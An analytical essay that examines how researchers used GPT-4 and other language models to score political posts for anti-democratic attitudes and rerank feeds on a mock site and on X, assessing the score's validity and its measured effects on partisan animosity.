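PolitiFeed, the mock site that Jia and colleagues built for their experiments, showed each participant 60 posts. Its engagement feed ranked them by total interactions, counting shares, comments and likes equally. If the polling-station post had the most interactions, it would come first in that feed. The downranking feed would put it 56th if 55 of the other posts had scale totals below 19. Some posts will tie, because there are only 17 possible scale totals for 60 posts. A platform would need a second rule, such as engagement, to order tied posts.

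### Three uses of the score

The downranking feed sorts posts by total score, with the least anti-democratic at the top. The content warning feed keeps the engagement order but blurs anti-democratic posts behind a warning until the user clicks to read them. The remove-and-replace feed also keeps the engagement order but swaps each anti-democratic post for a pro-democratic one from the set of 405.

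For downranking, the total scores only have to put posts in roughly the right order, and a small error moves a post a few places. Warnings and removal need a cut-off to determine which posts to blur or replace, so a small error near the cut-off can change whether a post is shown normally.

They also differ in what the user can notice. Someone who sees a blurred post can tell that the platform has judged it, but few people would notice that a post had moved from 1st place to 56th. Removal is just as hard to notice, and it prevents users from reading the post at all. Removing and replacing posts also makes an experiment harder to interpret, because users see both fewer hostile posts and more friendly ones, and a change in their attitudes could come from either.

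Jia and colleagues suggest other uses for the score. A site could use it to encourage people to reconsider a hostile post as they write it, or to choose which notifications to send.

### Reranking a live feed on X

Researchers can rate a fixed set of posts in advance, but a live feed brings new ones every time the user opens it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, adapted the method to work on X in real time. Their field experiment had 1,256 participants, who used their own accounts in the months before the 2024 US election. The team, which included three people from the earlier study, named the eight variables AAPA (antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity).

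The researchers did this without X's help. Participants installed a browser extension, a small program that can change the web pages a browser displays. When a participant opened the "For You" feed, X sent a batch of about 35 items, five of them advertisements. The extension caught the batch before it appeared on the screen and passed it to the researchers' server, which scored the posts, reordered them and sent them back.

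This added about three seconds when the feed first opened. Later batches load while the user is still reading, so the delay is rarely noticeable after that, and fewer than 3% of participants mentioned a slowdown. The team's technical guide, *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), recommends running the same process for the control group and discarding the result, so that loading speed doesn't differ between the groups.

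The server scored each batch of posts in two stages. First, a small language model, RoBERTa, picked out the political posts, using a broad definition that covered officials, activists, social issues, news and current events. The researchers had trained it on 45,000 posts that GPT-4 had labelled as political or not. The slower, paid model then had to read only the political posts, which saved time and money. However, a post that the filter did not classify as political could never count as AAPA, even if it expressed strong distrust of other people.

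GPT-3.5 Turbo, a faster model than GPT-4, then gave a yes or no for each of the eight variables. The researchers put up to ten posts in each prompt, so a feed with ten political posts needed eight requests instead of 80. If a request took longer than eight seconds, the server recorded the variable as absent, so a slow response could make a post look less hostile than it was, but not more. Because a post's score is the same for every reader, the server could store it and reuse it when the post appeared in another feed.

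A post counted as AAPA if it had at least four of the eight variables. The server then moved it down by a number of places equal to its current position times its score times ten, so a post in third place with a score of 5 moved down 150 places. Half of the participants viewed no more than 94 posts a day, so most people would not scroll that far. The treatment group saw 91% fewer AAPA posts than the control group.

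Oddly, the formula can leave a more hostile post well above a milder one. A post in first place with all eight variables moved down only 80 places, whereas one in tenth place with four variables moved down 400. The guide also describes a simpler option of moving every flagged post down by the same amount, such as 100 places.

An extension can reorder only the posts the platform has already sent. That is enough to push posts down, but raising posts of a particular kind is harder because the best examples may never have reached the user's browser. In a parallel experiment that increased exposure to AAPA posts, the researchers had to take them from the recent feeds of other participants with the same political leaning. X itself could choose from all of its candidate posts, and could also rerank the feed in its phone app, which the researchers' extension couldn't reach.

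The live prompts also ask whether a message *expresses* each attitude, whereas the earlier ones asked how far it would promote the attitude in readers, and they leave out the rules based on factors A, B1 and B2. Expression is easier to judge from text, but it is a separate assumption that a message expressing an attitude will promote it in readers. For example, a post that quotes a threat to condemn it contains the threat but may well make readers less tolerant of violence. Because the wording, scale and model all changed, the comparison between GPT-4 and the human raters is only indirect evidence about the scores on X.

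### Adding up or counting to four

The total, which ranges from 8 to 24, reflects how strongly a post shows each attitude. A count of variables reflects only how many attitudes are present, and the cut-off at four then determines which posts move. A ranking penalty based on the total grows gradually, whereas the cut-off gives no penalty to a post with three attitudes and a heavy one to a post with four.

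Two invented posts show how the rules can give different results. In the first, the writer calmly argues that if the other party wins in November, the governor should refuse to certify the result and party members should hold the statehouse by force, and promises to vote for any candidate who will do this. In the second, a man grumbles that he no longer invites Republicans to his barbecue, that they're wrong about the economy as usual, and that you can't trust anyone these days.

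The table sets aside the factor rules and uses only the three levels of rating. Anything above 1 counts as present.

| | Call to seize the statehouse | Grumble about Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Undemocratic practices | 3 | 1 |
| Partisan violence | 3 | 1 |
| Undemocratic candidates | 3 | 1 |
| Opposition to cooperation | 1 | 1 |
| Partisan animosity | 1 | 2 |
| Social distrust | 1 | 2 |
| Social distance | 1 | 2 |
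| Biased view of facts | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 12 |
| Variables present | 3 | 4 |

A feed sorted by total puts the call to seize the statehouse below the grumble. Under the rule used on X, the grumble drops out of sight and the call stays where it was. A less literal rater might also find opposition to cooperation in the call, which would raise its total to four.

The same problem can arise with real posts. Piccardi and colleagues looked at which variables occurred together in the posts that X recommended to their participants, and found three groups. Animosity, distrust, distance and biased views of facts tended to appear together, as did support for undemocratic practices, violence and undemocratic candidates. Opposition to cooperation formed its own group. A post that shows all four variables in the first group qualifies as AAPA. The second group has three variables, and these are the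 only ones that fit Voelkel and colleagues' definition of anti-democratic attitudes. A post could therefore express every attitude that they call anti-democratic and still be one variable short of qualifying.

Counting has two advantages for a live system. A fast model can answer yes or no more easily than it can choose between three levels, and a cut-off leaves most of the feed exactly as X arranged it. The drawback is that a single answer can decide where a post near the cut-off appears. If one request times out for a post with four variables, its count drops to three and it stays at the top of the feed, whereas losing one variable would lower its total on the 8-to-24 scale by at most two points.

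## Does the score measure the construct?

Premise 3 is that a scale can become a machine score that still measures the construct. The ratings in the democratic attitude model are worth adding up only if they reflect how far a post promotes anti-democratic attitudes, rather than something that often accompanies it, such as rudeness. Jia and colleagues mainly checked whether the model's ratings matched those of two researchers. Agreement is useful evidence, but the model and the researchers could agree closely while rating something other than the construct.

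### Kinds of evidence

In the early twentieth century, psychologists usually judged a test by how well it predicted an outcome. An aptitude test for pilots was good if high scorers went on to fly well. A loneliness scale can't be judged this way, because no outside fact establishes how lonely a person is. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl addressed this problem in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), arguing that a construct gets much of its meaning from a network of expected relations with other things. Loneliness, for example, should rise after a bereavement and fall when a person makes a close friend. If scores behave as the theory predicts, this supports both the scale and the theory. If they don't, at least one of the two is wrong, and the researcher has to work out which.

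Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, not of the test itself. A loneliness scale might be good enough to compare two towns but not to decide who gets therapy. Messick also described two general ways a measure can fail. It can leave out part of the construct, as a scale with questions only about friends would miss people who are lonely in their marriages. It can also measure something outside the construct, as a scale written in difficult language would partly measure reading ability.

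Researchers now look for several kinds of evidence, which the table applies to a loneliness scale and to the democratic attitude model.

| Kind of validity | What it concerns | Loneliness scale | Democratic attitude model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Coverage of the whole construct and nothing else | Questions about partners and family as well as friends | Rating rules that fit each variable's definition |
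| Convergent | Agreement with accepted measures of the same construct | High totals on an older scale too | Similar ratings from people who use the codebook |
| Discriminant | Separation from related constructs | Only a moderate correlation with shyness | Low totals for posts that are merely rude |
| Predictive | Relation to outside or later outcomes | Fewer visits from friends over the next month | Colder feelings among people who read high-scoring posts |
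| Consequential | Effects of using the measure | Whether people labelled lonely get help or stigma | Whose posts lose their audience |

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this vocabulary to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). Many systems already measure things that nobody can observe, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, although engineers rarely call this measurement. If a system is trained on arrest records, its risk scores reflect where the police make arrests as well as who commits crimes. Jacobs and Wallach argued that many of the harms people call algorithmic unfairness come from mismatches like this between a construct and its operationalisation.

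Wallach and colleagues applied the same approach to generative AI in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025). They separate the broad idea, the exact definition, the instrument and the resulting scores, which makes it easier to see what a dispute is about. For example, someone who thinks social distrust should not count as an anti-democratic attitude disagrees with the definition, while someone who accepts the definition but thinks "emotion or exaggeration" is a poor sign of distrust disagrees with the instrument. A higher agreement statistic would not resolve either dispute.

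Most researchers who use language models for measurement look for only one kind of evidence that their measurements are valid. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, searched eight leading journals and found 27 papers in which researchers had prompted a model to measure a social concept, covering 50 tasks. Nearly four-fifths of the tasks had a convergent check, usually against human ratings. Researchers reported no validation for eight tasks and examined only one kind of validity for 28 of the other 42. Desai and colleagues warn that relying on earlier measurements in this way can carry their mistakes into new systems. Jia and colleagues did better than most because they also tested their ranking on people.

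### Why a prompt needs its own validation

The survey questions have a good record when people report their own attitudes, but that record doesn't transfer to GPT-4's ratings of somebody else's posts. When researchers translate a loneliness scale into Japanese, they check it again with Japanese speakers even though the questions mean the same thing, and turning a survey into a prompt is a much bigger change than translating it.

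The prompt also changes the survey's content. Participants in Jia and colleagues' experiments answered four questions about undemocratic practices involving polling stations, court rulings, journalists and election results. The prompt replaces these with one rating from 1 to 3. Its list of undemocratic practices also includes encouraging political violence, which is a separate variable in the survey, so a post that calls for violence can count twice.

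The score fits even less well for biased evaluation of politicised facts, which is defined as scepticism about facts that favour the other party's view of the world. But a post meets the first factor in the prompt if it discusses a controversial issue "with a certain political stance", as most political posts do. An economist's careful argument for a higher minimum wage would score a 2 even if it didn't dispute any facts.

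The model is also part of the instrument. Unlike a questionnaire, which stays the same unless somebody edits it, a prompt can give different results when a company replaces the model behind it. When Jia and colleagues ran the same prompts on GPT-3.5, agreement with the researchers on partisan violence was less than half what it had been with GPT-4. A platform would have to repeat its checks every time it changed models.

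### How closely the raters agree

Jia and colleagues measured agreement mainly with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The table gives alpha for each variable and the share of posts that GPT-4 rated exactly as the researchers did. The comparisons with the models use the 200 test posts.

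| | Two researchers | GPT-4 and researchers | Exact matches, GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | .889 | .806 | 90.5% | .694 |
| Undemocratic practices | .798 | −.093 | 72.5% | −.003 |
| Partisan violence | .697 | .730 | 90.0% | .356 |
| Undemocratic candidates | .798 | .321 | 97.5% | .039 |
| Opposition to cooperation | .810 | .689 | 89.0% | .621 |
| Social distrust | .775 | .608 | 79.0% | .628 |
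| Social distance | .807 | .685 | 77.5% | .637 |
| Biased view of facts | .756 | .507 | 56.0% | .737 |
| Total | .895 | .778 | – | .761 |

The .895 for the two researchers is high, but they had developed the codebook themselves, and people who write a codebook together share an unwritten understanding of it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) shows how low agreement can be without that understanding. The three, all doctoral students in political science, independently rated texts from 14 published studies, with no training and no discussion of hard cases. They agreed well on negative campaigning (alpha = .869) but not on emotive rhetoric (alpha = −.022). "Emotion or exaggeration" is a factor in all eight of Jia and colleagues' prompts, so two people new to the codebook might agree much less than the two researchers who wrote it.

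GPT-4's total scores had a rank correlation of .754 with the researchers' totals, where 1 would mean the same order. They differed from the researchers' totals by an average of 1.235 points (the mean absolute error) on a scale from 8 to 24. The researchers gave a 1 in 79.2% of their ratings, so the average post was only between 1.7 and 3.3 points above the minimum. A useless model that gave every post an 8 would therefore have a mean error in that range. GPT-4 did better than this, but by less than the length of the scale suggests.

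### A good total with a bad part

The figures are lowest for undemocratic practices and undemocratic candidates, two of the three variables that fit Voelkel and colleagues' definition of anti-democratic attitudes. For each of these two, the researchers gave 99% of the test posts a rating of 1 and rated only about two of the 200 higher.

Alpha is very unstable when a category is this rare. If one rater gives a 2 to three of 200 posts, another gives a 2 to two of those three, and both rate everything else 1, alpha is .798. If the second rater had given a 2 to only one of the three, alpha would be about .50. Nakamura and colleagues found the same problem in four of their studies, where alpha was below .45 even though raw agreement was above 85%. The researchers' high alpha on these two variables is therefore weak evidence, and so is GPT-4's alpha of .321 for candidates, since GPT-4 matched the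 researchers on 195 of the 200 posts.

GPT-4 did poorly on undemocratic practices, even allowing for how rarely posts support them. Its rating differed from the researchers' on 55 posts. At most two of these can be posts the researchers rated above 1, so GPT-4 must have rated at least 53 posts as showing some support for undemocratic practices when the researchers found none. Giving every post a 1 would have matched the researchers' ratings 99% of the time.

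The likely cause is the rule that gives a post a 2 for name-calling or emotion alone. On the six more common variables, the researchers gave ratings above 1 about 27% of the time, so many of the posts must have had some such feature. If the researchers had applied the printed rule to undemocratic practices, they would have given many more than two posts a 2. It seems they judged whether a post actually supported such practices, while GPT-4 followed its instructions. If so, a better rule might fix much of the problem. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote an unclear codebook for one task, their alpha rose from about .27 to .64, and several recent models came close to that.

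A total can hide a failure like this. In the invented example below, the researchers and the model rate five posts. Only post 5 supports an undemocratic practice.

| Post | Researchers: other seven variables | Researchers: practices | Researchers: total | Model: other seven variables | Model: practices | Model: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
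| 3 | 12 | 1 | 13 | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| 4 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| 5 | 18 | 3 | 21 | 17 | 1 | 18 |

The two totals rank the posts in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1, and the mean error is only 1.4 points. Yet the model failed to identify the one post that supports an undemocratic practice and wrongly rated three others as supportive. The other seven variables determine the order because they differ by up to 11 points between posts, while the rating for undemocratic practices differs by only 2.

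Jia and colleagues give a similar reply. The two variables were nearly always 1 in the researchers' own ratings, so they contributed little to the hand-ranked order, and GPT-4's errors on them didn't seem to affect the overall ranking much. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking for these posts, and GPT-3.5's results support it. GPT-3.5's alpha for candidates was close to zero, but its total agreed with the researchers about as well as GPT-4's did.

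The reply is much weaker as a defence of the name "democratic attitude model". A variable that almost never changes has almost no effect on how a feed ranks posts, so the order of these posts depended on the other six variables. The test set can't show whether the model recognises support for undemocratic practices or candidates, because hardly any of its posts expressed such support. Ordinary users might write many more such posts in the week after a disputed election, and a platform would then be relying on the least tested part of the score.

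### An angry insult and a calm call for violence

Two invented posts give a simple test of discriminant validity. In the first, a parent writes that the Democrats on the school board are clowns and liars and that their new bus timetable makes her furious. In the second, a man writes calmly, without insulting anyone, that if the other party wins in November, members of his own party would be right to use force to keep the winners out of office. He says he has considered the alternatives and thinks this is best.

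Under the prompts' rules, the first post contains name-calling and emotion but supports nothing undemocratic. The second contains neither, but it supports violence, which also counts as an undemocratic practice. The prompts for violence and undemocratic practices have no rating for this combination, because a 2 is for posts without such support and a 3 also requires name-calling and emotion. Where a rating is in doubt, the table gives the insult the lower one and the call for violence the higher one.

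| Variable | Insult, lowest reading | Call for violence, highest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 3 | 1 |
| Undemocratic practices | 2 | 3 (no rule applies) |
| Partisan violence | 2 | 3 (no rule applies) |
| Undemocratic candidates | 1 (no rule applies) | 1 |
| Opposition to cooperation | 3 | 2 |
| Social distrust | 3 | 2 |
| Social distance | 1 (no rule applies) | 2 |
| Biased view of facts | 2 | 2 |
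| Total | 17 | 16 |

Even on these terms, the downranking feed would show the call for violence above the complaint about the buses. The readings favor the method by assuming that GPT-4 would give a 3 where it has no rule to follow. It might well, because it also has the variable's name and definition. But the platform would then be relying on the model's own interpretation of the construct, which borrowing a scale was meant to avoid.

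Emotion has a large effect on the score even without hostility. A post with emotion and none of the other factors gets a 2 on six of the eight variables. If a mayor wrote that she was heartbroken by the flooding in her town, the rules, applied literally, would give her post a total of 14. The score seems to respond more to heated language than to anti-democratic content.

Some of this sensitivity is legitimate. Name-calling is close to what partisan animosity means in a post, and an insult probably makes many readers feel colder towards its target. GPT-4 also agreed with the researchers more closely on partisan animosity than on any other variable. So the total may be a fairly good measure of partisan hostility, the attitude that Jia and colleagues' feeds were mainly meant to reduce. The problem is that these rules also count hostility as evidence of support for violence or rigged elections.

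Agreement statistics can't detect the problem, because the researchers and the model used the same codebook. A better test would compare four groups of posts: angry and calm ones that support something undemocratic, and angry and calm ones that don't. If the totals differed more between angry and calm posts than between posts with and without undemocratic content, the score would mostly be measuring tone. Jia and colleagues don't report this comparison, which would take perhaps 200 posts and an afternoon of computing.

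The prompts used in the field experiment on X are better in this respect because they leave out name-calling and emotion. Under them, the man's post should count as supporting both violence and undemocratic practices, and the parent's as supporting neither. But Piccardi and colleagues support their scores by citing the agreement that Jia and colleagues found with the earlier prompts. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) treats a prompt's wording as a source of variation that researchers should measure, as they do differences between human raters. On that view, the prompts used on X are a new instrument, and their similarity to the earlier ones is a reason to expect similar agreement but does not establish it.

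### Outcomes and consequences

The direct test of predictive validity is whether people who see fewer high-scoring posts come to feel warmer towards the other party. An experiment on a whole feed can show this, but it is less informative about each of the eight variables separately. In an exploratory analysis of the political posts each participant had viewed, Piccardi and colleagues tested which variables predicted colder feelings at the end of the study, allowing for feelings at the start. They report three: partisan animosity, opposition to cooperation and biased views of facts. None of these is among the three variables that fit Voelkel and colleagues' definition of anti-democratic attitudes.

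This fits the suspicion that the useful part of the score is about hostility, but the evidence is thin. Participants saw fewer posts with some of the other variables, which makes any relation harder to find. People who see many hostile posts may also differ from other users in ways the analysis didn't cover. The outcome was a thermometer rating, which would not show the effect of a post that made readers more willing to accept a stolen election without making them dislike anyone.

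Consequential validity would suffer if the model scored some groups' posts more harshly than others'. Of the political posts that X recommended before any reranking, the model classed 34.3% as AAPA in Republican participants' feeds and 28.5% in Democrats'. The difference could be real, or it could arise because the model rates one side's slang as more hostile. Jia and colleagues warn that a model may misunderstand the language of a particular community. Comparing the model's scores with human ratings separately for each kind of feed would help to distinguish these explanations, because overall agreement can be high even if the errors fall mostly on one side.

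### Newer evidence on language models as raters

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are old models, and newer ones may well do better. The best case for newer models comes from Nakamura and colleagues, who rated texts themselves and gave the same codebooks to 13 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the seven tasks where the three human raters agreed most, their average alpha was .61, and every model except the oldest had an average agreement with them of between .47 and .64. In the other seven tasks, agreement among the humans fell to .28, and the models' agreement with them fell to between .29 and .44.

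The models and the humans also had trouble with the same texts. In the more reliable tasks, the models matched the third human about 89% of the time when the other two agreed about a text, compared with 66% when the two disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like machine error is ambiguity in the text or the codebook. They suggest running several models and having people review the texts on which the models disagree. A platform could do this cheaply with a sample of its posts.

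Earlier work was less encouraging. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested fairly small open models on real codebooks for protests, political violence and party manifestos to find out whether such models follow a researcher's definition of a word or the meaning they learned in training. They found that a detailed definition in the prompt can make performance worse. The two weakest models in Nakamura and colleagues' study also did worse with the clearer but longer codebook. These results are a reason to use a capable model rather than the small, fast ones that a platform would prefer for scoring millions of posts.

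A model's ratings may agree well with human ratings on individual texts and still lead to wrong conclusions about groups of texts. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 rating tasks from published social science with 18 models, then used the ratings to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing on economics than another's. With the best models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human ratings. The rate was 5% for detecting humour but over 65% for some models on political ideology. Careful prompting made almost no difference, and the rate was no lower on tasks where humans agreed well.

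The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Baumann and colleagues treat the human ratings as correct, whereas Nakamura and colleagues point out that other careful raters would have produced somewhat different ratings. Some of the 31% might therefore appear if one human team replaced another. But this is not a reason to dismiss the whole figure, since the risk was no lower where human raters agreed.

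Ranking a feed doesn't involve testing hypotheses, and an occasional wrong rating only misplaces a post. The risk arises when a platform uses the same scores to evaluate its feed. For instance, the finding that participants on X saw 91% fewer AAPA posts depends on the same classifier that chose which posts to move. It shows that the reranking worked as designed, but if the classifier mostly detects angry language, then the reranking mostly reduced angry language. A platform could guard against this by having people rate a random sample of posts from both versions of the feed. Baumann and colleagues found that as few as 100 human ratings often protected better against false positives than a huge number of machine ratings.

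A model giving the same answer every time is not reassuring either. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) reports five runs of a model scoring texts for constructs from a survey. The runs agreed almost perfectly, with coefficients of at least .994, but the paper concluded that "consistency is not validity". *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) similarly calls agreement with human raters necessary but not sufficient. It says that there is no longer any serious dispute about whether language models can label text at scale, and that the argument is now about what the labels mean.

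### A philosophical objection

All of these checks assume that agreement with other evidence is a reason to trust a measure. In *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016), a paper on well-being questionnaires, Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron accept this logic in principle but criticise how researchers apply it. They argue that researchers concentrate on correlations between questionnaires and other variables, and largely ignore the question of what well-being is.

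A woman who has had few opportunities and has learned to expect little may report that she is satisfied with her life. Her answers may be steady, match what her friends report and predict her mood next week. A satisfaction scale would pass these statistical checks with people like her. But many philosophers would deny that her life is going well, and correlating the scale with another satisfaction measure could not settle whether they are right.

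The same objection applies to the democratic attitude model. Even if every figure in the table of agreement rose to .95, and high-scoring posts reliably made readers colder towards the other party, it would still be an open question whether an angry post about closed polling stations is bad for democracy. That depends on what democracy requires of citizens who believe that officials have wronged them, which political philosophers have long debated.

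The best reply is that construct validation has room for the missing arguments, and the fault is in how people practise it. Cronbach and Meehl's network includes theory, so a good philosophical argument about well-being can be a reason to change a scale. Researchers also don't have to settle a concept before they measure it. People built useful thermometers long before they had a sound theory of heat, then used each to improve the other. Political scientists could similarly use a rough measure of anti-democratic attitudes to find posts that their definitions handle badly.

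This reply is persuasive for research, where a poor measure mostly wastes time and somebody can correct it later. It is less persuasive for a feed, which acts on the measure while people are still arguing about it. Alexandrova and Haybron's criticism also offers practical advice to anyone writing a codebook, which is to give a reason for each rule. For example, Jia and colleagues themselves added "emotion or exaggeration", which counts against a post on six variables. Someone should explain why a citizen's anger threatens democracy before a platform applies that rule.

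## Does optimising the score change people's attitudes?

Premise 4 is that optimising the score improves the value among the people affected. A score that measures its construct imperfectly can still help if people who see fewer high-scoring posts become less hostile. Researchers have tested this twice on a mock site and once on X. Each time, participants whose feeds had fewer high-scoring posts near the top felt less animosity than those with engagement-ranked feeds. The difference was about five points out of 100 on the mock site and about two on X.

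### Seven groups on a mock site

In March 2023, Jia and colleagues randomly assigned 1,380 Democrats and Republicans to seven groups of about 200. Six groups read 60 political posts on PolitiFeed, and the seventh went straight to the questionnaire. Three of the feeds used the researchers' own ratings of the posts: one downranked posts, one added content warnings, and one removed and replaced posts. The other three ranked posts by engagement, ranked them by date, or balanced liberal and conservative sources. Participants spent just under seven minutes on the feed on average. They then rated the other party on the 0-to-100 feeling thermometer, which the researchers reversed so that a higher number means more animosity.

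The table compares each group with the engagement group, controlling for party. Cohen's d is the difference divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, and people usually call a value of about .2 small. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the feeds had no effect. The last column is the p-value multiplied by 21, the number of possible pairs among seven groups.

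| Group | Difference in animosity | Cohen's d | Reported p | p × 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feed | −8.07 | .40 | <.001 | .003 |
| Downranking | −4.97 | .25 | .02 | .39 |
| Chronological | −4.82 | .23 | .02 | .46 |
| Remove-and-replace | −4.48 | .20 | .04 | .73 |
| Content warnings | −3.21 | .18 | .10 | 1 |
| Ideologically balanced | −0.95 | .06 | .65 | 1 |

Participants who saw no feed were the least hostile, and they are the best guide to how hostile the others would have been if they had never visited the site. Compared with that group, people who read the engagement feed were about eight points more hostile and people who read the downranking feed about three points more, although the three-point difference could easily be chance. So downranking seems to have prevented roughly three-fifths of the increase seen with the engagement feed, rather than making people friendlier than they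 were before. That would still be worth having on a platform whose users will read about politics anyway.

The comparison with a chronological feed is less favourable to the method. Jia and colleagues predicted that their three feeds would outperform the chronological one, but none did. The downranking and chronological groups differed by less than 0.2 points.

One likely reason is that the engagement feed was unusually bad. On Twitter, Milli and colleagues found 0.24 standard deviations more out-group animosity in engagement-ranked posts than in a chronological feed. Any order that ignored engagement might therefore have helped on PolitiFeed. Jia and colleagues accept that engagement ranking may be the main danger and that platforms could consider chronological order. They argue that platforms like to curate their feeds, and that the score lets them do so without the extra hostility. That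 is a sensible commercial argument, but the PolitiFeed experiment doesn't show that the construct was necessary.

Support for undemocratic practices did not change significantly under any feed. It averaged only 15.6 out of 100, so it had little room to fall, and Jia and colleagues note that it was also harder to shift than animosity in the megastudy. Still, the experiment measured participants on only this one of the three attitudes that Voelkel and colleagues call anti-democratic.

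Jia and colleagues also report that the benefit came mainly from weak partisans, though they hadn't planned this analysis in advance. The contrast is clear for the remove-and-replace feed, where d was .42 among weak partisans and .14 among strong ones. For downranking, the figures were .29 and .22. Only the first of these is statistically significant, but they are so close that the two groups may well have responded alike. If the pattern is real, the feeds have the least effect on the people whose hostility is most worrying.

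### Correcting for 21 comparisons

If the feeds had no effect, testing 21 pairs at the usual .05 threshold would still produce about one false positive on average. Jia and colleagues said they would use a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, but the p-values they print for the March experiment appear to be uncorrected. For downranking, the difference of 4.97 has a standard error of 2.11, which gives an uncorrected p-value of about .019; they report .02.

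If the p-values were corrected for all 21 pairs, only two would stay below .05. They are for the comparisons of no feed with the engagement feed and with the ideologically balanced feed (about .04). None of the results for the three new feeds would remain significant.

That standard is harsh, because few of the 21 pairs are relevant to the method. A fairer correction might count only the three comparisons between the new feeds and the engagement feed. Even then, the p-value for downranking would be about .056, just over the threshold. The March experiment is therefore only suggestive by itself, and the claim depends a good deal on whether the result replicated.

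### The repeat with machine ratings

The reduction in animosity appeared again in June 2023, when Jia and colleagues recruited 558 new participants and compared three feeds: one ranked by engagement, one that downranked posts using the researchers' ratings, and one that downranked them using GPT-4's. Animosity averaged 74.8 with the engagement feed, 69.0 with the researchers' ratings (d = .27) and 69.3 with GPT-4's (d = .25). Jia and colleagues describe the p-values, .02 and .036, as corrected, and the published averages are consistent with that if the groups were about the same size.

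On the same assumption, combining the March and June results for the human-ranked feed gives a reduction of about 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 2.4 to 8.4. This is fairly good evidence that moving hostile posts down a political feed lowers animosity, compared with ranking the posts by engagement. However, the new participants in June read the same January posts as the March participants, and Jia and colleagues suspect that the age of the posts is why animosity was lower in all groups the second time. The June study also had no chronological feed, so it could not test whether ranking by the score works better than ordering posts by date.

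The machine ratings worked about as well as the human ones, which is encouraging for automating the ranking. This is also consistent with the suspicion that the useful part of the score is partisan hostility, which GPT-4 rated accurately.

### What participants thought of the feeds

Jia and colleagues asked participants to rate PolitiFeed from 1 to 7 on whether it was worth their time, satisfying and helpful. The engagement feed averaged 4.5, downranking 4.8 and remove-and-replace 5.2. Democrats preferred the downranking feed to the engagement feed, while Republicans rated the two about equally. Both parties preferred remove-and-replace.

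The evidence on time spent is weaker. In March, people spent an average of 489 seconds on the downranking feed and 400 on the engagement feed, but a few very long visits probably inflated the first figure. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 75 seconds less on the downranking feed to about 250 seconds more, so the experiment doesn't rule out a substantial loss. The June averages were much closer, at 310 and 326 seconds for the two downranking feeds and 318 for the engagement feed. But the researchers had asked everyone to read 60 posts, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they would have come back the next day.

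Content warnings caused the most resentment. Participants rated their agreement with four statements, for example that the platform had threatened users' freedom of expression or tried to manipulate them. Those who saw warnings agreed more than those with any other feed (d between .57 and .77), a much larger difference than any effect on animosity. The other two new feeds did not raise this concern.

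Jia and colleagues suggest that this resentment explains why warnings did less to reduce animosity, and say the warnings backfired among conservatives. Republicans averaged 74.7 on animosity with warnings and 72.4 with the engagement feed, while Democrats averaged 75.3 with warnings and 82.0 with the engagement feed. The explanation is plausible, but the overall test for a difference between the parties was far from significant (p = .40), so the apparent backfire may be due to chance.

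The remove-and-replace feed restricted what participants could read more than warnings did, yet participants with that feed were less worried than those who saw warnings. People seem to have objected to interference they could see. Low concern about downranking is therefore weak evidence that users would accept it if a platform told them about it.

### The score on people's own feeds

PolitiFeed showed participants only strangers' political posts. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used the same eight variables to rerank participants' own feeds on X.

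Two experiments ran in parallel. In one, with 727 participants, the browser extension moved AAPA posts down the feeds of a randomly chosen half. In the other, with 529, it added AAPA posts to the feeds of half. The remaining participants kept X's own order. Everyone used X unchanged for three days, then the treatment ran for seven. Participants rated their feelings towards people in the other party before the ten days and again on the day after. The extension also placed short surveys in the feed, styled as posts with a yellow background.

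Recruitment ran from 7 July to 14 August 2024. Jia, who helped lead the study, recalled in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power* that Donald Trump survived an assassination attempt and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race during this period. The researchers admitted only partisans who used X in a desktop browser and whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. About a third of the posts participants viewed were political, and about a tenth of the whole feed counted as AAPA.

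The table gives the effects reported in the 2024 preprint by Piccardi and colleagues, with 95% intervals. All survey outcomes are measured on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Less AAPA | More AAPA |
|---|---|---|
| AAPA posts seen, against control group | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth to other party, day after | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth to other party, in feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
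| Anger, in feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, in feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

The published abstract reports the same pattern, with warmth shifting by more than two points in each direction. A news release from the journal's publisher, Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, also reports it.

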